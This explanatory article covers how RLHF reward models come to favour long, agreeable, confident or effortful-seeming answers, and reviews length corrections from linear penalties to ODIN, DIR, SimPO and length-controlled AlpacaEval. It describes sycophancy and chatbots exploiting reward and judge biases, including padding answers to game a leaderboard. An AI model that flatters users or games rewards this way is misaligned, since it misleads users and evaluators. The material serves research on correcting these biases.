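# Length-bias corrections and their limits for agreement, confidence and apparent effort

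## How learned rewards come to favour length, agreement, confidence and apparent effort

Length bias is the tendency of a reward model to score a long answer above a short one of the same quality. A reward model is a program, usually an adapted large language model, that scores individual answers after being trained on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers use the scores to train chatbots and to choose among drafts of a reply, so a bias in the reward model shows up in what the chatbot writes. The best-known corrections for length bias use the number of tokens in an answer, which a program can count without error. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

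Reward models also tend to favour answers that agree with the user or sound confident, and there is some reason to suspect that they favour answers that appear to have taken effort. No program can count these traits as it counts tokens. Researchers disagree about whether length corrections also work for these traits, and the disagreement is partly about how each trait comes to affect the reward.

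### From comparisons to scores

Training starts from preference data:

$$D=\{(x_i,\;y_i^{+},\;y_i^{-})\}$$

Each entry in a preference dataset contains a prompt $x$, the answer $y^{+}$ that a rater chose and the answer $y^{-}$ that the rater rejected. The raters may be paid crowdworkers, website visitors or language models.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

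$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. The larger an answer's lead in score, the more often a rater should choose it. Equal scores give each answer an even chance, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance.

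The reward model is the scoring function that fits the recorded choices best:

$$\hat r=\arg\max_{r}\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{+})-r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big)$$

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The calculation doesn't include the raters' reasons, so choosing an answer raises its score by the same amount whether the rater chose it because it was correct or because it was long.

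Developers then train the chatbot, which the literature calls the policy and writes $\pi$, to earn high scores without drifting far from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the original model, and a larger $\beta$ lets the reward pull harder. This is the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*; many other papers use the same letter for the weight on the KL term, which is $1/\beta$ here. The problem has an exact solution, in which each answer's original probability grows or shrinks with the exponential of its reward:

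$$\pi^{*}_{\beta}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

A developer can also use the reward model without any further training, by best-of-N sampling:

$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y_1,\dots,y_N\sim\pi_{\text{base}}} r(x,y_i)$$

The chatbot writes $N$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally good, but one is twice as long as the other. If raters pick the longer one 60% of the time, perhaps because it looks more thorough, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$ higher than the shorter one's. This gap is not a fitting error, because the rewards reproduce the raters' 60/40 split exactly.

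Suppose further that the original model writes each answer half the time. After KL-regularised training, the share of long answers is 60% at $\beta=1$, 88% at $\beta=5$ and 98% at $\beta=10$, although the quality of the answers has not changed. Best-of-N returns the long answer whenever at least one draft is long, which happens 94% of the time with four drafts and more than 99.9% of the time with ten. It would return the long answer just as often if the raters had preferred it only 51% of the time.

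Shapira and colleagues prove the general rule. Let $g(x,y)$ measure any trait of an answer, for instance 1 if it is long and 0 if it is short. Training then changes the average level of the trait by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}_{\beta}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}\;\approx\;\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(g,r)\quad\text{for small }\beta$$

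A trait spreads if it correlates with high reward among the answers that the original model writes. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change in frequency also scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the trait's original frequency, so training has little effect on a trait that the original model almost never shows. When $\beta$ is large, a trait may spread even though answers that have it score lower on average, because a few of those answers with extremely high scores can dominate the exponential.

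The covariance between a trait and reward doesn't show why the two go together. Raters may like length as such. Longer answers may also contain more of what the user asked for, in which case some of the covariance reflects real quality, and a correction that removed all of it would also remove some of the reward for that quality. The toy case avoids this difficulty by making the two answers equally good, which is rarely true in real preference data.

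### The evidence on length

Researchers had noticed since at least 2020 that models wrote more after this kind of training, and had mostly blamed the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced most of the effect to the reward models. They used seven-billion-parameter Llama models and three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human ratings of long answers to open questions. Stack contains pairs of answers to technical questions, with upvotes used in place of ratings. RLCD contains synthetic dialogue, with losing answers generated using instructions such as a request for unhelpful output. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and optimised a chatbot against it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that approximates the KL-regularised solution.

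| Result in Singhal and colleagues | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, among answers to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens per answer, before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
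| Win rate over the original model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the original model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the fourth row, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, rewards barely rose within bins, so almost all of the chatbot's gain came from writing longer answers. On Stack, more of the gain remained within bins, perhaps because answers were already close to the length limit when training began.

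For the last row they threw the learned reward away and trained on length alone:

$$R^{*}(y)=1-\left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The length-only reward rises until the answer reaches a target length (156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack, 120 for RLCD), then falls. A panel of language-model judges that imitates human annotators compared the trained models' answers with the original model's on 500 held-out prompts per task. Training on length alone did about as well as training on the learned reward.

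Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have had a length bias of their own, so they also sampled eight answers from the original model and kept the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD these answers were longer than those of the length-trained model, yet they won only 48% and 52% of comparisons, so length alone was not enough to win. A likelier explanation for the length-trained model's results is the researchers' hypothesis that a model under pressure to write more while staying close to its original style ends up writing more descriptively. Without the KL term, which keeps the model close to the original, the win rate of the length-only reward fell to 53% and 51% on the same two tasks. The experiment still shows that three reward models, trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, gave hardly better guidance than a formula whose only input is the token count.

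In the first two rows of the table, raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the reward models' scores tracked length closely. They tracked it most closely on WebGPT, where the raters' preference for length was weakest. Singhal and colleagues followed each training example through several rounds of training and found that the reward models learned little from most of them, with predictions that stayed near even odds. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. Length seems to have been easy to learn in data that were otherwise hard to learn from. Balancing the pairs by length did not reliably solve the problem. On WebGPT it removed the reward model's correlation with length, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

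These models were small and the study is now dated. However, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still found biases of length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five more recent reward models, although some of the newer ones penalise verbosity.

### Agreement

Agreement is the degree to which an answer endorses the stance that the user has stated or implied. It becomes sycophancy when the facts or the merits do not warrant it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of preferences that Anthropic had collected for helpfulness. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and fit with the user's views, and then predicted the rater's choice with

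$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted list of named features in place of the single score. Each $\phi_i$ is $+1$, $0$ or $-1$, depending on which answer shows more of the feature, and the weight $\alpha_i$ gives the feature's influence. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. No single feature shifted the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

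Because several features affect the reward at once, stronger optimisation does not necessarily produce more sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues optimised against the reward model behind Claude 2, best-of-N sampling lowered two of their three measures of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning raised two of the three.

Later work suggests that the agreement effect is smaller and depends more on the dataset and the kind of claim. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three preference datasets for how far they validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one exceeded the share in which it was the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community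 Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. But on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it.

The toy case is therefore a poor model of agreement. Two answers that differ in length can be equally good, but when the user is right, an answer that agrees is usually better than one that does not. Much of the covariance between agreement and reward thus reflects real differences in quality. How much depends on what the users in the data claimed and who rated the answers.

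### Expressed confidence

Confidence can also enter the reward by affecting how well raters notice mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the outputs, and a separate group marked their errors. The researchers also checked 300 examples per error type themselves to estimate the true error rates.

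The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive text. They marked cautious text as containing more factual errors than ordinary output, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues could not tell which way that relationship runs, since people may simply perceive good answers as more assertive. The comparison of error counts is better evidence for a bias, because it checks the raters' judgement against an independent count. Asking raters to score accuracy separately would not keep confidence out of the data, because accuracy scores also shift with tone.

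### Apparent effort

The evidence on apparent effort, meaning how much work an answer seems to have taken, comes from psychology and concerns people judging things other than language-model answers. Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt proposed in 2004 that people use the effort behind a product as a shortcut to judging its quality, especially when quality is hard to assess. They called this the effort heuristic. In *The Labor Illusion* (2011), Buell and Norton reported a related effect from five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. People could prefer a site that showed the work it was doing during a search to one that returned identical results at once.

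Someone rating a chatbot's answer on an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position, so a similar effect is plausible, though not safe to assume. Ziano and colleagues repeated two of Kruger's experiments in 2023. According to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, they found support for one but not the other, and a revised attempt at the latter gave a mixed result. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) prompted some participants to think that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent, and found that the inference from effort to quality was very easy to change. The effect can also reverse. In experiments by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, reported in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, telling people that a drawing had taken great effort lowered their ratings of everyday creative work.

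No published study appears to have isolated the effect of apparent effort on the scores given by a reward model or a language-model judge. Such a study would hold an answer's content and length fixed and vary only the signs of effort, such as a remark that the writer had checked every figure twice. Studies of length cannot replace it, because longer answers also look like more work. Some of the preference for length that researchers have measured may therefore be a preference for apparent effort.

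### What the count provides

A token count is the same no matter who runs the program. It requires no knowledge of the facts, the user or the work behind an answer, and a chatbot in training cannot make a long answer count as a short one. Agreement is harder to measure because one must work out what the user believes, and to tell sycophancy from warranted agreement, one must also know whether the user is right. Expressed confidence depends on wording and tone, and apparent effort is an impression that may have little to do with any work done. A correction for these traits needs either some other measurement or a method that does not require one.

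## How length penalties, normalisation and separated rewards work in training

A developer can correct length bias while training the reward model on raters' choices, after that training ends, or while training the chatbot against the reward model. The simplest correction leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts from the chatbot's reward for every token it writes.

### A fixed price per token

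The linear length penalty replaces the reward with

$$r_\lambda(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,|y|$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\lambda$ is the price of one token in units of reward. Extra text then pays off only if it earns more reward than it costs.

Suppose the reward model scores a 200-token answer at 1.0 and a 400-token answer to the same prompt at 1.6. The last column shows the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the penalised scores.

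| Price per token, $\lambda$ | Short answer | Long answer | Implied chance that a rater prefers the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 65% |
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 0.003 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.005 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 40% |

The ranking flips where the price of the extra tokens equals the lead in reward:

$$\lambda^{*}=\frac{1.6-1.0}{400-200}=0.003$$

Whether the ranking should flip depends on where the long answer's lead of 0.6 came from. If the long answer contains a useful step worth 0.5 and the other 0.1 comes from raters' preference for length, the right penalty is 0.0005 per token, and the long answer should stay ahead. If the two answers have the same content, the right penalty is 0.003 per token, and they should tie. The scores and token counts are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which penalty is right.

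One way to choose $\lambda$ is to require that the penalised reward have no linear correlation with length:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(r-\lambda|y|,\;|y|\big)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,|y|)}{\mathrm{Var}(|y|)}$$

The penalty per unit of length that removes the linear correlation between reward and length is the slope of a regression of reward on length. Using this slope treats the whole relation as bias, including any part that reflects useful content. The slope also becomes outdated during training, because the covariance between reward and length changes as the chatbot's answers change. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, therefore treated the penalty as a constant and tuned it by trial.

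Early length penalties worked poorly. Singhal and colleagues added $(1-|y|/N)\,s$ to the reward, where $N$ is a maximum length and $s$ is a running average of the reward's standard deviation, so each extra token lowered the reward by $s/N$. On WebGPT and Stack, training failed to increase the reward. On RLCD, the penalty shortened the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred the penalised model's answers to the unpenalised model's only 44% of the time.

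In the same experiments, rescaling the rewards by their running mean and standard deviation shortened WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 128 with almost no loss in preference (49%). It did worse on the other two datasets. Still, some of the growth in length evidently depended on how strongly training optimised the reward, and a developer could reverse that part without measuring length.

Models do train successfully with more recent penalties. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. A penalty of 0.08 per token cut the model's average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Other researchers have used a penalty of 0.001 per unit of length. Different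 reward models' scores span different ranges, so the two penalties are hard to compare, and each new reward model needs its own search for a suitable value.

### Estimating the correction from scores

A constant price also assumes that each additional token brings the same unearned reward, whether it is the fiftieth or the thousandth. Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, drop this assumption. They take a finished reward model, collect its scores for a set of answers and estimate a curve $\hat b$ that gives the typical reward at each length. The corrected score is what remains after subtraction:

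$$r_{\text{cal}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\hat b\big(\mathrm{len}(y)\big)$$

Length here is the number of characters, which a program can count as reliably as tokens.

The curve comes from LOWESS, a robust form of locally weighted regression. To estimate the typical reward at each length, LOWESS takes a fixed fraction of the dataset, the answers closest in length, and fits a straight line to them, giving the nearest answers the most weight. Huang and colleagues justify the straight lines by assuming that the bias changes slowly enough for a line to approximate it well over a short range. The fraction is called the bandwidth, and a very small one makes the curve follow noise, while a very large one brings it close to a single straight line.

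In the worked example, suppose the typical reward is 0.7 for answers of the short one's length and 1.2 for answers of the long one's. Calibration leaves 0.3 for the short answer and 0.4 for the long one, so the long answer still scores slightly higher. If the typical reward stays flat beyond that length, calibration subtracts nothing more for longer answers, while a linear penalty would keep growing.

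Estimating the curve removes the need to guess how large the length penalty should be, but it separates bias from quality no better than the regression slope does. The curve also averages over many prompts. When Lamparth and colleagues applied the calibration to five reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length across prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037, yet choosing answers by the calibrated scores in best-of-N sampling did not reliably give better ones.

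### Separate outputs for length and quality

ODIN makes the separation inside the reward model. A reward model turns an answer into a long vector of internal features, and a final linear layer turns the vector into a score. Chen and colleagues give this layer two outputs, $r_Q$ for quality and $r_L$ for length, and train them with three losses:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\big[r_Q+r_L\big](x,y^{+})-\big[r_Q+r_L\big](x,y^{-})\Big)$$

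$$\mathcal L_{\text{length}}=\big|\rho(r_Q,|y|)\big|-\rho(r_L,|y|)\qquad\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{orth}}=\big|\mathbf w_Q\cdot\mathbf w_L\big|$$

The ranking loss fits the sum of the two outputs to the raters' choices. The length loss uses $\rho$, the Pearson correlation within a training batch, and reaches its minimum of −1 when $r_L$ has a correlation of 1 with length and $r_Q$ has a correlation of 0. The orthogonality loss pushes the two outputs' weight vectors, $\mathbf w_Q$ and $\mathbf w_L$, to be perpendicular, so that the outputs draw on different features. Chen and colleagues also normalise the weights, because otherwise training could minimise the last two losses by setting every quality weight to zero.

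If raters chose partly by length, $r_L$ can capture that part of the preference during training. The developer then discards $r_L$ and trains the chatbot on $r_Q$ alone.

On about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-rated conversations, the quality output's correlation with length was −0.03. Its accuracy on unseen choices was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. Rank correlations with length also nearly vanished. Chen and colleagues suggest this as a reason why ODIN beat the linear penalty, because subtracting a straight line can only remove a linear relation. They compared chatbots with similar average answer lengths to keep the GPT-4 judge's bias towards longer answers from affecting the result. When answers averaged 210 tokens or more, chatbots trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even when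 the latter's training included a length penalty and a cap on extreme rewards. Eight students who compared answers of similar average length also preferred ODIN's.

A correlation near zero did not mean that the preference for long answers had gone, however. The test set shows this when divided according to which answer was longer:

| Accuracy on unseen choices | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
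| Pairs in which raters chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Pairs in which raters chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of the pairs. These figures imply that the ordinary reward model favoured the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%, so ODIN still favoured longer answers more often than the raters did. A plausible explanation is that the length loss measures correlation across answers to different prompts, treating chosen and rejected answers separately. It does not directly control which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher.

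Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, compare the two answers in a pair directly. Their method, DIR, also replaces correlation with mutual information, written $I$, which registers any statistical dependence:

$$\max\; I\big(\text{prediction};\,x,y_1,y_2\big)-\eta\, I\big(\text{prediction};\,b\big)$$

The label $b$ records whether the chosen answer is the longer one, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Mutual information is hard to calculate exactly, so Li and colleagues train a small classifier to predict $b$ from the difference between the reward model's internal features for the two answers. The reward model learns to predict the raters' choices while making the classifier's predictions less informative. Li and colleagues first considered predicting the exact token count, but judged it too difficult.

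They then used PPO to train two eight-billion-parameter Llama models with several corrections. PoE has a separate component learn the length bias. ALBM penalises the correlation between reward and length, much as ODIN does. InfoRM compresses the reward model's internal features without using any information about length. The table gives average accuracy on nine tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following.

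| Correction in Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.83 | 55.68 |
| Linear penalty, 0.001 per unit of length | 61.36 | 56.54 |
| PoE | 63.14 | 57.85 |
| ALBM | 63.92 | 57.72 |
| InfoRM | 62.80 | 55.34 |
| DIR | 66.20 | 59.25 |

The linear penalty did worst on the first model and beat the baseline on the second. However, trying only one penalty weight is a weak test of the method, and the averages hide large changes on individual tasks. On the first model, the penalty lowered accuracy in grade-school mathematics from 83.93 to 75.97 and raised it in reading comprehension from 66.50 to 78.90. InfoRM, the only correction in the table that doesn't use length, did no better than the baseline.

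DIR had the best average on both models in a comparison run by its developers. But it only reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.533 to 0.468 on RM-Bench, a standard test set for reward models. On a separate benchmark of difficult user requests, the first model's answers fell from 754 tokens to 679 and won 54.3% of comparisons with the baseline's answers. It seems a correction can improve a chatbot while leaving much of the correlation in place, and some of the remaining correlation may reflect real quality.

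### A length term in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on the preference pairs themselves. It has no separate reward model, so there is no score from which to subtract a penalty. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put the penalty into the objective from which DPO is derived:

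$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda|y|\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the weight on the KL term, which is $1/\beta$ in the notation of the previous section. The exact solution has the same form as before, with the penalised reward in the exponent:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda|y|)/\tau}$$

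Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda|y|+\tau\log Z(x)$$

The constant $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities sum to one, depends only on the prompt. It therefore cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's, and the loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^{-}\mid x)}+\lambda\big(|y^{+}|-|y^{-}|\big)\right)$$

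With $\lambda=0$ this is standard DPO.

The last term makes the chatbot learn more from pairs in which raters preferred the shorter answer, even though the term is positive when the preferred answer is longer. A pair's influence on the chatbot is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the whole expression in the large brackets. At the start of training the chatbot is identical to the original model, so the two logarithms are zero and every pair has an influence of 0.5 in standard DPO. With the length term and $\lambda=0.01$, the earlier pair of 200-token and 400-token answers has $m=2$ if raters preferred the long answer, and its influence falls to 0.12. If they preferred the short one, $m=-2$ and the influence rises to 0.88.

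Park and colleagues tested the length term with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. But standard DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. Adding the length term kept answers close to the original model's length.

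At a given KL weight, the length term did not statistically significantly change how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answer to the one that raters had preferred. Raising the KL weight can also shorten answers, but it limits every other change that training makes as well. When answer lengths were equal, chatbots trained with the length term and a low KL weight had higher win rates than standard ones trained with a high KL weight, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries.

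Part of the bias appeared only outside the training data. Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward, $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$, had little or no positive correlation with length on the original pairs. On answers the trained chatbots wrote, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in this reward, even in models trained with the length term.

The term had modest effects in later experiments by Li and colleagues. It shortened one model's answers by about 7% and another's by 1%, raised win rates by around 2.5 percentage points, and left average accuracy on the nine tests almost unchanged. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a different change to DPO, which alters how the likelihood of a long answer enters the loss, shortened answers by 10% to 40%.

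Park and colleagues note that the derivation also holds for penalty functions other than a count, but someone has to supply the function. They caution that the method may not suit biases other than verbosity.

### Dividing by length

Meng and colleagues (2024), in *SimPO*, replace DPO's implicit reward with the average log-probability per token, and drop the original model from the formula:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\tau}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\tau}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

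$$P(y^{+}\succ y^{-}\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y^{+})-r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y^{-})-\gamma\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is only a scale factor, and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred answer should lead. According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), one purpose of this design is to make rewards rank answers in the same order as the chatbot's own probabilities, which DPO often fails to do.

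Without the division, length would severely distort training, because every token adds a negative number to an answer's log-probability. If the tokens in both example answers average −0.5, the 200-token answer totals −100 and the 400-token answer −200, although their tokens are equally predictable. The division gives both answers a score of −0.5. Without it, and with $\tau=1$, the preferred answer would start 100 points behind if it were the longer one, and the pair would have full influence on training. If it were the shorter one, it would start 100 points ahead and the pair would have almost no influence. The chatbot would therefore learn nearly everything from pairs in which the longer answer was preferred.

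Meng and colleagues conclude that SimPO performs well without exploiting length bias. SimPO differs from DPO in several ways at once, however, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of normalisation. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, ran a cleaner test by keeping DPO's comparison with the original model and only dividing by length:

$$r_{\text{LN}}(x,y)=\frac{\tau}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

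The factor $1/|y|$ also scales the update, so a long answer changes the chatbot less than its number of tokens otherwise would. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this change made answers about 10% shorter. The win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 barely changed, from 42.29% to 42.37%, but the length-adjusted win rate rose from 41.88% to 44.27%.

A linear penalty, a calibration curve and ODIN's length output each include a value for how much reward length earns, which either a developer sets or training estimates. Normalisation includes no such value and only changes the score from log-probability per answer to log-probability per token. It would divide by the same number of tokens even if raters disliked long answers.

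Zhao and colleagues argue that maximising the normalised score is equivalent to maximising a penalised score for some penalty per token, which may vary with the prompt. Let $s(y)$ be the score before division by length, and let $c$ be the highest value of $s(y)/|y|$ among all answers to the prompt. Then $s(y)-c|y|$ is zero for the best answer and negative or zero for every other, so the same answer scores highest under both rules. But $c$ is the best answer's score per token, not an estimate of how much raters overvalue length.

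A developer also cannot safely divide an ordinary reward model's rewards by length. Log-probability has a natural zero at certainty, but a Bradley-Terry reward has no natural zero, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice. In the worked example, dividing the rewards of 1.0 and 1.6 by length gives 0.005 for the short answer and 0.004 for the long one, so the short answer wins. Subtracting 1 from both rewards before dividing gives 0 and 0.0015, so the long answer wins.

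Dividing by length can itself create a length bias, as happened in the training of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The original form of GRPO divides the update for each answer by the answer's length. If a wrong answer gets a score of −1 relative to the others in its group, each token receives an update of −1/200 when the answer has 200 tokens, but only −1/400 when it has 400. Long wrong answers therefore lose less probability per token than short ones, and wrong answers tend to get longer. Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, removes the division for this reason. In such training a program often checks the final answer, so the bias comes from the update rule rather than from a rater's preference for long answers. Developers also use length terms in reasoning models to save computation. They may want shorter reasoning even when the extra steps make answers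 slightly better, whereas a correction for length bias would ideally leave those steps alone.

### What each correction takes from the token count

| Correction | What it takes from the count | When it needs the count |
|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty | The exact length of each answer, multiplied by a price | For every answer the chatbot writes in training |
| Post-hoc calibration | The length of each answer, here in characters, as a position on a fitted curve | To fit the curve, then for every answer scored |
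| ODIN | The correlation between length and each output within a batch | Only while the reward model trains |
| DIR | Which of two answers is longer | Only while the reward model trains |
| Length term in DPO | The difference in length between the two answers in a pair | For every preference pair |
| Normalisation in SimPO and DPO | The length of each answer, as a divisor | For every preference pair |

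A linear penalty relies most heavily on the token count, because the chatbot trains directly against it. Training could exploit any error in the measurement, but a token count has none. DIR needs only a yes-or-no label for each pair, and neither DIR nor ODIN measures the answers the chatbot later writes. Normalisation uses the count most narrowly, since dividing by $|y|$ makes sense only because a log-probability is a sum with one term per token.

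## How length-controlled AlpacaEval removes length by regression

Length also distorts the tests developers use to compare finished chatbots, because the language models that judge them tend to favour long answers too. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) corrected one such test. They fitted a regression to predict the judge's preferences from the difference in length and two other terms, then predicted the preferences again with the difference in length set to zero. The method changes neither the judge nor the chatbots, and it measures only the length of an answer.

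### The benchmark

AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The chatbot under test answers each instruction, and a judge compares the answer with one from a fixed baseline model. In the version that Dubois and colleagues corrected, GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge. For each instruction $x$, the judge's output $f$ is the probability that the tested model's answer $y_m$ is better than the baseline's answer $y_b$. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage:

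$$\mathrm{WR}(m,b)=100\cdot\mathbb E_x\big[f(y_m,y_b,x)\big]$$

Dubois and colleagues wanted a corrected score to keep two properties of win rates. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and the win rates before and after two models swap roles add up to 100%.

The benchmark's developers randomised the order in which the judge saw the two answers, but at first they did nothing about length, because human annotators had shown a similar preference for longer answers. But entrants on a public leaderboard could easily exploit that preference. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%, and it fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

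Length-controlled AlpacaEval uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were the same length as the baseline's. Nobody can observe this win rate directly, because each answer has a fixed length.

### The regression

The regression predicts the judge's preference from a model term, a length term and an instruction term:

$$P(y_m\succ y_b\mid x)=\sigma\Bigg(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(y_m)-\mathrm{len}(y_b)}{\mathrm{sd}\big(\mathrm{len}(y_m)-\mathrm{len}(y_b)\big)}\right)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Bigg)$$

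The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. The instruction term accounts for performance that varies by task, since a baseline may be much better at programming than at other tasks. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the instruction's difficulty, and the $\psi$ weights determine how much that difficulty matters for each model.

The length term divides the difference in length by its standard deviation, so a value of 1 means the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. A tanh then maps this value to between −1 and 1, because extra words should matter less once an answer is much longer. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the judge responds to length.

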